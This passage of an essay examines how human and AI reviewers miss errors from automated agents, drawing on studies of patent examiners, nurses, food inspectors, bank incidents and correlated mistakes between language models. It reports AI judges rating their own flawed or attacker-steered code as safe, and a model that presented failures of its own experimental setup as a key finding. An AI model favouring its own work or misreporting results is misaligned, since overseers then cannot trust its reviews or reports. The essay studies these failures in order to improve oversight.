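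Sampling costs much less than reviewing everything, so its cost alone does not explain why the firms did so little of it. U.S. Bank already had years of results when it stopped testing. Acting on the results costs more, because every missed item suggests that there are more to find and that the firm needs more people to look for them. A manager who has no money to hire them may prefer not to know how many items were missed.

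Software can now clear a queue without contractors. In April 2026 the OCC issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank, a small New York bank whose controls had not kept up with its growing payments business (American Banker, *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*). The bank sorted its alerts with an automated system. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the OCC found that the system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that needed further review. Many alerts are false alarms, so a high closure rate is not wrong in itself. But the OCC also found that the bank's independent testing was weak, which would have made it harder to tell false alarms from alerts that the system should have passed to a person.

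## Do reviewers miss more when they have more to review?

The earlier example assumed that a clerk misses one in ten bad payments when unhurried and half when rushed. Researchers have measured how scrutiny changes with load among patent examiners, food inspectors, doctors and laboratory volunteers. Most found that people catch less as their load grows, though the size of the drop varies and some kinds of load made no visible difference.

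Reviewers with more to review usually have less time for each item, and often see more requests that repeat earlier ones. Companies also tend to give an agent more work once it makes few errors, so errors become rarer among the items a reviewer sees. Each of these three changes can raise the miss rate by itself, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Less time for each item

American patent examiners do a job much like the clerk's. An examiner receives applications, usually at random within a technical field, searches for earlier inventions and decides whether to grant a patent. The law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant the patent.

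Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.16 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion cuts the hours that the Patent Office allots per application by roughly 10 to 15%, so the paper could compare each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion. The last column below shows how much higher the grant rate was than at the lowest grade, after adjusting for years of experience.

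| Pay grade | Hours allotted, artificial intelligence | Hours allotted, compound tools | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

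Without the allowance for experience, the total rise is almost 19 points. Promotion changes more than the hours. The last two steps also free examiners from a senior colleague's check, but about two-thirds of the rise came before those steps. Higher pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners also get raises within a grade, where their hours stay the same, and their grant rates there eventually fell as they gained experience.

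A higher grant rate is a problem only if the extra patents are bad, and Frakes and Wasserman found signs that many were. After these promotions, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, and the inventions they approved were less likely to also win patents in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Examiners also made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Similarly, a hurried payments clerk might notice a wrong total but miss an invoice that the company paid last month under another number.

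These figures allow a rough check on the clerk's assumed miss rates. About 32% of applications failed overall, so raising the grant rate by ten percentage points removes between a quarter and a third of the refusals. If a clerk who caught 90% of bad payments lost the same share of catches when review time halved, the miss rate would rise from 10% to between 33% and 40%. This estimate is a little below the 50% assumed earlier, and it assumes that all the lost refusals were correct.

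The shortage of time made examiners more likely to approve, because refusing takes more work than granting. An approval screen that requires a reason only for rejections creates the same imbalance.

Food inspectors can also run short of time, especially near the end of the day. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 inspections in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. They compared the violations that the same inspector cited at the same establishment on different occasions. For each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day, the next inspection yielded 3.7% fewer violations and took about 3% less time. After three hours, that amounts to about 11% fewer violations.

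When an inspection was likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time, inspectors cited 5% fewer violations and spent about 4% less time on the visit. They found violations at about the same pace as usual, so Ibanez and Toffel attribute the drop to inspectors wanting to avoid working late rather than to tiredness.

The risk of finishing late had no detectable effect on citations for critical violations, the kind most directly linked to food poisoning. But the estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from 9% fewer critical citations to 4% more. If there was no effect, inspectors may have done the most important checks thoroughly and skimped on the rest. Each hour already worked did seem to reduce critical citations by about 3%, though the evidence is weaker than for lesser violations.

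Part of the decline over the day may also occur because kitchens inspected later are cleaner. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied 8,375 restaurant inspections in Las Vegas, where an inspector often visits several restaurants in one casino or shopping mall. Restaurants received 21% more penalty points when they were inspected first than when the inspector had already visited another establishment in the building, which gave them an average of 84 minutes' warning. The difference was largest for faults that staff can fix quickly, such as not washing their hands when required. It was about as large when Makofske left out later inspections that began more than an hour into a shift, so inspectors' tiredness could not explain it.

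Some of what looks like fatigue in Ibanez and Toffel's figures could be restaurants tidying up because they were forewarned. But forewarning would not explain why the risk of working late mattered in their study, and Makofske's result doesn't show that fatigue is harmless.

### The same request again

Doctors' computers show them reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and warnings about drugs that may harm a patient. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Each typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

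A clinician's likelihood of accepting any one reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. At that rate, a clinician who gets five per visit accepts about half as large a share as one who gets three. Acceptance also fell independently by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. More than a quarter of reminders were such repeats. After dismissing a reminder once, clinicians dismissed 88% of its repeats, and for drug warnings they dismissed 99.9%.

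But clinicians with more patients or more appointments a year accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues. This is limited evidence that workload doesn't matter, because someone with few appointments a year may work only two days a week and be just as rushed on those days. The records also did not cover time pressure or interruptions.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether new reminders lose their effect as clinicians get used to them. Only one of the six did, and it was about flu vaccination, which many patients have already had elsewhere by late in the season. But six is a small number, and in an earlier study that they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

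These records of real work show associations rather than causes. For example, patients who set off many reminders may have more urgent problems for the doctor to deal with. However, Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of public health messages that gives some support for a causal link. In that trial, each extra message a week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%.

Nobody also checked which of these overrides were mistakes. Many overrides are correct, and a repeated reminder probably tells the doctor little. The study therefore measures how often clinicians followed the computer's prompts, not how many errors they missed or how many patients came to harm.

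*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) counted 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing over two months in 2013. Warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites are almost always right, and users clicked past 9% to 23% of them, depending on the browser and the type of warning. Warnings about a site's security certificate are often false alarms caused by a badly configured server. Firefox users clicked past 33% of these and Chrome users 70%.

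By default, Firefox remembered a user's decision about a certificate, while Chrome asked again every time. Akhawe and Felt found that more frequent warnings were associated with less attention. Firefox also required three clicks to get past the warning, while Chrome required one, so repetition may explain only part of the gap. When Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

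In both settings, people seem to respond partly to how often a warning has proved useful. Ancker and colleagues suggest that this may be probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as doing so helps. A clerk who approves an agent's payments can likewise learn that close checks almost never find a problem.

### When errors are rare

Psychologists have studied rare errors mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. In a mock baggage check, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Other laboratories have replicated the result many times. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that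 untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

Experience does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers watching for hazards. Targets are even rarer in their real work than in most experiments. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as a payment does in a review queue, unlike the brief signals people watched for in older vigilance experiments.

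A reviewer who often finds one kind of error can still miss another. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which one kind of target was four times as common as the other. People missed 5% of the common targets and 37.5% of the rare ones. The rare targets were also harder to find, and a smaller gap remained when both kinds were equally common. A clerk who corrects wrong budget codes every day may therefore still miss a rare fraudulent payment.

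Some increase in misses is rational. In signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on uncertain evidence, a reviewer should hold an item when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong hold / cost of a wrong release)

Here p is the share of items that are bad. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence, such as an unfamiliar account number, appears with a bad item than with a good one. If both mistakes are equally serious, the ratio has to exceed 1 when half the items are bad, and 99 when one in a hundred is. A reviewer who follows this rule misses a larger share of bad items as they become rarer, but also raises fewer false alarms. People who label data for AI systems showed this pattern in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), where their misses fell and their false alarms rose as targets became more common.

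The formula also implies that people should be much more suspicious when a wrong release does far more harm than a wrong hold. They do adjust, but perhaps not enough. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared still affected people's searches more than its reward did.

Inattention is probably the larger cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Habit can also contribute, since people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" may start to give that answer before they have finished looking.

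The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including making people respond more slowly, having them work in pairs and adding common targets to the search. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. Since slower responses didn't help, extra time in a review queue may do little for a reviewer who no longer expects to find anything, though it would probably help a rushed patent examiner.

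Pooling several people's judgements doesn't fully solve the problem either. It usually reduced errors in the labelling study. But in one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Adding more people's judgements did not reduce the misses, because a majority vote misses any target that most people miss.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where a miss does no harm. Miss rates in real work can be very high, up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners in some studies. But these rates also depend on how hard the targets are to see, so they do not measure how much rarity contributes to misses.

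### Why a better agent is harder to check

Suppose the agent that pays suppliers improves, and the share of bad payments falls from 1% to 0.1%. The clerk still reviews 80 payments a day at an unhurried pace, but now sees a bad one about every two and a half weeks instead of almost every day. If the clerk still misses one in ten bad payments, the number released falls by 90%. If the clerk misses four in ten because bad payments are rarer, the number released falls by only 60%.

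The company is still better off with the improved agent. But the clerk now stops about one bad payment a month, compared with three or four a week before, and a manager may reasonably ask whether the company needs the check. If the company raises the volume to 200 payments a day because the agent is more reliable, as many bad payments go out as before the improvement, even if the clerk still has as much time for each payment. The fourfold increase comes from the mock baggage check, where targets became 50 times rarer rather than ten, so the real increase could be smaller.

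Early research on AI agents suggests that reviewers relax after a run of good work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article had reminded them to check more carefully. The interviews did not show how long such care lasts. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling confident.

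Food inspectors also seem to look harder after they have found problems. Ibanez and Toffel report that for each violation an inspector found at one establishment, the inspector found about 1.7% more violations at the next. Each violation found at the establishment before those two added about 1%. A reviewer of a very reliable agent would seldom find a problem that prompts them to look harder.

AI reviewers can also check less when errors are rare, though apparently for a different reason. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked a smaller model's drafts with a tool that looked up one line of a company's accounts at a time. In almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile, given the costs stated in the prompt. It missed more errors only because it looked up fewer figures.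 It corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure.

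## How much does a second reviewer add?

If one clerk misses too many bad payments, a company can have a second clerk check them again. Suppose each clerk misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 20% of 20% of the time, and 4% of errors get through. If the two tend to miss the same errors, more get through:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

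Here p₁ and p₂ are the two clerks' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the clerks miss errors independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. With r at 0.5, 12% of errors get past both clerks, compared with 20% for one clerk alone. The second clerk catches only 40% of the errors the first misses, instead of the 80% they would catch if r were 0.

Clerks who work separately can still have correlated misses. Suppose two-thirds of errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each clerk misses 60% of the rest. Each clerk then misses 20% of all errors, and both miss 36% of the hard third, or 12% of all errors. Their misses have a correlation of 0.5 because the same errors are hard for both. Adding a third clerk would lower the share that everyone misses to about 7%, compared with less than 1% if the three clerks' misses were independent.

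A less accurate reviewer who makes different mistakes can therefore be a better addition. A second clerk who misses 40% of errors, independently of the first, reduces the share of errors that get through from 20% to 8%.

Second reviews also take time. Suppose the company has two clerks and the agent prepares 160 payments a day. Each clerk has six minutes per payment if they divide the work, but only three if both check every payment. At the miss rates assumed earlier, 10% for an unhurried clerk and 50% for a hurried one, dividing the work lets 10% of bad payments through. Double-checking lets 25% through if the misses are independent, and 37.5% if r is 0.5. Double-checking would catch more bad payments than dividing the work only if each hurried clerk missed less than about 32% of them with independent misses, or less than about 17% with r at 0.5. The rough estimate from patent examiners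 was 33% to 40%.

### Two nurses checking one dose

Hospitals have studied second checks more closely than banks have. Many require two nurses to verify a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse checks the prescription, the calculation and the syringe without hearing the first nurse's answers. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals some of the answers, such as the drug's name, and the second may simply confirm them.

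*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of these doses. The nurses double-checked about 94% of the doses that required it, but only 1% of the required checks were independent. Almost all the others were primed, although the policy explained the difference and included a flow chart.

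The nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they completed a required double check and 71 per 100 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. These rates are high partly because they count any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the results are consistent with anything from 35% lower odds of an error with a full check to 21% higher. The checks may have helped a little, but they fell far short of the 80% reduction expected from an independent reviewer who misses 20% of errors.

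For other medicines, nurses could choose to ask for a second check, and did so for about a quarter of doses. Among these medicines, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Nurses who ask for help may have a specific doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

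Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, so most of them can't show how much independence helps.

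Westbrook's team later tested that in a simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses checked sets of medicines containing planted errors, both alone and in pairs that checked independently, in random order. Single nurses caught 66% of the errors and pairs caught 78%. If each nurse in a pair had done as well as when working alone, and their misses had been uncorrelated, the pairs would have caught about 89%. The formula gives the observed 78% when the correlation is about 0.5.

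Part of the shortfall probably came from reduced effort rather than shared blind spots. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to try less hard at a task when someone else shares it. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Pairing had no clear benefit for them, but experienced nurses caught 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs.

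Loafing can cancel the benefit of the second check. If having a partner raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 30%, and the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, then 19.5% of errors get through, about as many as with one reviewer working alone.

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. An American children's intensive care unit dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines, and errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. Other changes in the unit could have hidden a small effect. Defenders of the rule can also point to the simulation, where independent checks helped experienced nurses. Westbrook answers that nurses overwhelmingly called such checks unworkable on a busy ward, where each second check takes six to nine minutes.

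Load weakens the second check as well as the first. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, high workload and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses don't follow double-checking rules. It also warns that a documented check may not have been independent. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams practised time-critical emergencies. Researchers identified 29 errors that the double check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had checked the incorrect step and passed it.

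### Two mistaken payments at Citigroup

In August 2020 Citibank, Citigroup's main banking arm, was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but sent about $900 million, according to Lake (2025) in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*. The bank required three people to approve such a payment, one more than ordinary maker-checker requires.

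The trial court found that the software could pay the interest only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to divert the principal to an internal account by filling in three fields. The maker filled in one, and all three people believed that this was enough. A warning said that money would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount. They expected the interest to leave, so the warning gave them no reason to stop.

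All three approvers shared the same wrong belief about how the software worked, so they would probably have approved the payment even with an hour to spare. High volume did not cause this failure. Their misses on this error were almost perfectly correlated, and a fourth approver with the same training might not have improved the chance of catching it.

Some lenders refused to return the money. A trial judge let them keep it, but an appeals court ruled in Citibank's favour in September 2022. Law360 (2022) reported that the appeals court called the earlier result a "huge windfall" for the lenders.

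Citigroup's other famous mistake happened in April 2024 and became public in February 2025. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, traced it to four payments totalling $280 for a customer's account in Brazil. A check for possible sanctions violations had blocked the payments, and they remained stuck after the bank cleared them. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros. The employee had to delete these but didn't, and the bank credited the customer with $81 trillion. A second official, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error.

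A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the $81 trillion payment 90 minutes after the bank had posted it. The bank reversed it several hours later. An extra $81 trillion is much harder to overlook in a bank's balances than in a string of digits on an awkward screen. The later check probably worked because it used different evidence, whereas the second official had looked at much the same entry as the first.

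No money left Citigroup. The bank told Lake that its preventive controls would have stopped a payment of this size from going out. A smaller error might have been harder to spot in the balances, and if the money had gone to an outside supplier, catching the error after 90 minutes could have been too late.

These two cases became news because the sums were enormous, so they can't show how often a second reviewer catches an error. Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw. Several former regulators and risk managers told them that near misses of that size were unusual at American banks.

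### When one AI model checks another

A company whose agent prepares more payments than its clerks can read may use another AI model as a reviewer. How much the second model adds depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

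This agreement rate, which is different from the r in the formula, matters when a reviewer checks work by doing the task itself and comparing answers. Such a reviewer approves an error only when it makes the same one. Suppose it gets half of the questions the maker failed wrong too. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, the reviewer approves 30% of the maker's errors, compared with 17% if wrong answers matched only by chance.

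Buying the second model from another company helps only modestly. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only two percentage points more often than other pairs in the first collection and seven points more often in the second. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

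Accuracy made a larger difference. In the first collection, agreement on wrong answers was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models make fewer errors, but another good model is more likely to make the same ones. These results come from exam questions and models that companies have since replaced. Exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer, so agreement could be lower on open-ended work such as writing code.

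### Do models favour their own work?

Researchers have often found that models acting as judges prefer their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this may be justified, since a stronger model often writes the better answer. Tasks with checkable answers help separate merit from bias. According to a later paper, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that most of the harm from self-preference on such tasks occurred when the judge's own answer was wrong.

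Khullar and colleagues tested how ten models' ratings of an action change when the action appears to be the model's own. They presented a piece of code or a tool command either in a new conversation, as material from the user, or as something the model had just produced. Models tended to rate it as safer and more correct when they appeared to have just produced it. Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

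The bias was strongest for bad work. When models rated their own code patches in a new conversation, working patches scored higher in 99% of comparisons with failed ones. This fell to 92% when the models were asked for a rating later in the same conversation, and to 89% when they wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Letting the models reason more did not reliably help.

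The effect shrank or disappeared when another model or a person had actually written the work. A company that tests its AI reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code may therefore overestimate how strictly the reviewer will judge its own output.

In Guey and Bougault's *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models showed little or no tendency to protect their own drafts. They had to accept or reject corrections to drafts that broke an explicit instruction, and a fixed program had confirmed both the fault and the correction. Perhaps a clear rule leaves less room for bias than a general question about whether code is safe, though the code experiment differed in other ways too.

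Much office work has no such rule. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second copy of Astra could check every number in that report and still accept the conclusion.

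In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model could have this preference without recognising its own work. If it produces a cluttered chart because it judges clutter to be informative, it will also choose that chart over a cleaner one. Moving the review to a new conversation should reduce the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, but the model would still apply the same mistaken standard.

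## When do people override a hold or skip the check?

Most holds can be overridden, because a hold that nobody could lift would eventually stop something urgent. But a second reviewer adds nothing if the first can release an item alone. Investigations at a trading firm, a hospital, a payment company and a stockbroker describe how people bypassed or skipped checks on fairly ordinary days, sometimes when they had no obvious reason to hurry.

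### 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in British financial markets, gives a minute-by-minute account of the order. The FCA and the banking regulator both fined the firm. A tool that traders used to build such orders was unavailable, so the trader typed this one straight into the order system, which accepts either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units. Each unit cost about $7,684, so this created sell orders worth $444 billion across 349 stocks.

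The trader then checked the total in only one field. The price feed behind that field had failed and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A window opened at 08:56 with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds a line would have taken 24 minutes. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the override without reading the whole list. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks, which the trader could not override. According to the FCA, these blocks stopped 58 orders. The number of orders is presumably lower because some orders broke more than one limit.

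One of the soft blocks applied to orders with a total value above $100 million. Its warning should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price data. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window, for final confirmation, which showed a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

Automatic controls stopped most of the order before and during trading, as the FCA's figures show:

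| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The Prudential Regulation Authority says $196 billion of orders entered the trading system. The FCA (2024) puts the figure at $189 billion, which leaves out seven orders that the system refused. The system was spreading the sales over the day, so the firm had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the orders. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

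A hard block on the total value would have stopped the whole order. The firm's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the firm did not extend it to London until 11 days after the error, when it set a limit of $4 billion there. London did have a hard block on the value of each stock order, but the limit was $2 billion. The firm later cut it to $250 million.

In *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, the law firm Linklaters suggests that the trader who clicked past 711 warnings and then a total of $196 billion may have picked up the habit from using the screen, where one click dismissed the whole list of warnings. An earlier incident on the same desk supports this. In November 2020, a trader closed a warning about price limits and sent the order, and explained that the pop-up appeared frequently. The warning was justified, because a software update had applied limits meant for clients'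 orders to the firm's own trades.

Managers had also received evidence that soft blocks were weak. In August 2020, internal auditors reported that managers in another part of the equities business, which used the same order system, did not monitor traders' overrides.

Between January 2020 and February 2021, some equity derivatives traders at the firm changed the maximum size themselves in a system that quotes prices to clients. They made about 985 changes, including 31 increases. The firm's rules required a risk committee to approve such changes, but the traders didn't know that.

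### The people watching for errors

Two teams at the firm were supposed to spot bad orders as they traded. The team that normally watched this desk's orders was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year. On 2 May its staff were on leave, and at 08:48, a few minutes before the error, it handed monitoring over to a desk that usually watched orders from outside clients. The covering desk received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, within six seconds of the orders reaching the trading system, and escalated none of them.

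The covering desk's staff were busy phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling, and answering clients who wanted to know the same thing. They could have found the answer in the alerts on their own monitoring system, which showed that all 284 orders came from a single trader.

The other team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The FCA gives the same numbers but calls them "information alerts" in one place and suspension alerts in another. The remaining eight were manageable but covered very little of the money at risk. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

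The trader found the error at 09:07 while checking a junior colleague's booking on a separate risk screen. It showed a negative position of $800 million, growing quickly, where the trader expected a positive one of just over $1 billion. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 15 minutes after entering it. As with Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, the check that worked used evidence other than the screen where the error began.

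When many alerts arrive together, the order in which staff read them also matters. In May 2018, a client asked the same firm to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company at the day's closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff handled rejections one after another, in a system that didn't rank them by size or link related ones. They split the purchase into two smaller orders and sent one, for two million shares, before the closing auction ended, but noticed the rejected sale only afterwards. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. A clerk who reviews payments in order of arrival could likewise spend an hour on small invoices while a large fraudulent one approaches its deadline.

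### Medicines held for a pharmacist

Many hospitals keep medicines on the ward in computer-controlled cabinets. A cabinet normally holds a medicine until a pharmacist has verified the doctor's order, which is a form of quarantine. In an emergency, a nurse can override the hold and take the medicine before the pharmacist has checked the order.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) describes a US federal investigation of a death that followed such an override at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. On 26 December 2017, a patient waiting for a scan asked for something to calm her claustrophobia, and a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. A nurse could not find it under the patient's name in the cabinet, so she switched to the override, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list. The cabinet listed drugs by their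 generic names, so the first match was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

The screen showed a red warning that overrides were for urgent orders. The nurse read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front, gave the injection and left. About half an hour after the drug came out of the cabinet, staff called for emergency help because the patient had no pulse, and she died early the next morning.

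A pharmacist had approved the correct drug ten minutes before the nurse took the wrong one, so the nurse was not waiting for an approval. The nurse used the override to get around a failed search. It also gave access to many more medicines than the doctor had ordered for this patient, including some of the most dangerous in the hospital. According to *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, an analysis in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, the hospital had no specific precautions for removing vecuronium by override, although the drug was on its high-alert list.

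The inspectors recorded signs of haste. A technician told them the scanning department was fully booked that day and would have sent the patient back if nobody had brought the drug. The nurse was on the way to another task and was explaining it to a trainee while using the cabinet.

The nurse also told the state nursing board that overrides were an everyday practice. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports testimony that an upgrade to the hospital's records system was delaying medicines, and that the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around the delays. LAist reports the nurse's claim that this patient alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. The nurse had an interest in showing that the practice was normal, and the hospital had not confirmed the account. But if the account is accurate,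 the red box appeared about seven times a day for one patient and no longer gave nurses useful information.

Research elsewhere suggests that non-urgent overrides are common. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of studies of automated dispensing cabinets, cites several that describe unnecessarily frequent overrides. Possible causes include poor training and confusion about which overrides the rules permit. One study in the review found that inconveniences such as queues at the cabinet could also encourage nurses to work around it. *Nurses' perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets* cites a 2008 American survey in which almost a third of frontline nurses said they always or frequently had to queue. In the paper's own survey, in Qatar, close to two-thirds of nurses rarely queued, so the pressure to override probably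 differs a good deal between hospitals.

After the death, Vanderbilt stopped letting nurses take vecuronium by override, but it could not sensibly do the same for every dangerous drug. In November 2018, a hospital pharmacist showed the inspectors rocuronium, another paralysing drug, in the same kind of cabinet. Nurses could still find it by typing two letters, and they could still override the hold because emergency teams may need the drug at once. A hard block on such a drug would prevent some fatal mistakes but might cause other deaths by delaying treatment.

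Nurses can also scan a package's barcode at the cabinet to confirm which medicine they have taken. *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets* reports a survey of 52 operating-room nurses and 29 intensive-care nurses. Among the operating-room nurses, 48% said they scanned the barcode in at most two cases out of ten, compared with 10% in intensive care. In the operating-room group, 37% said they used the cabinet under their own login in at most two cases out of ten, and 94% agreed that colleagues took medicines under someone else's login every day.

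Yet 94% of the operating-room nurses said they recorded at least nine in ten medicine removals. The cabinet's log would therefore look nearly complete, but its entries would often be under the wrong person's name. A record of payment approvals would have the same problem if clerks shared a password, and an auditor who checked only for missing entries would not notice it.

### The alert that looked like a duplicate

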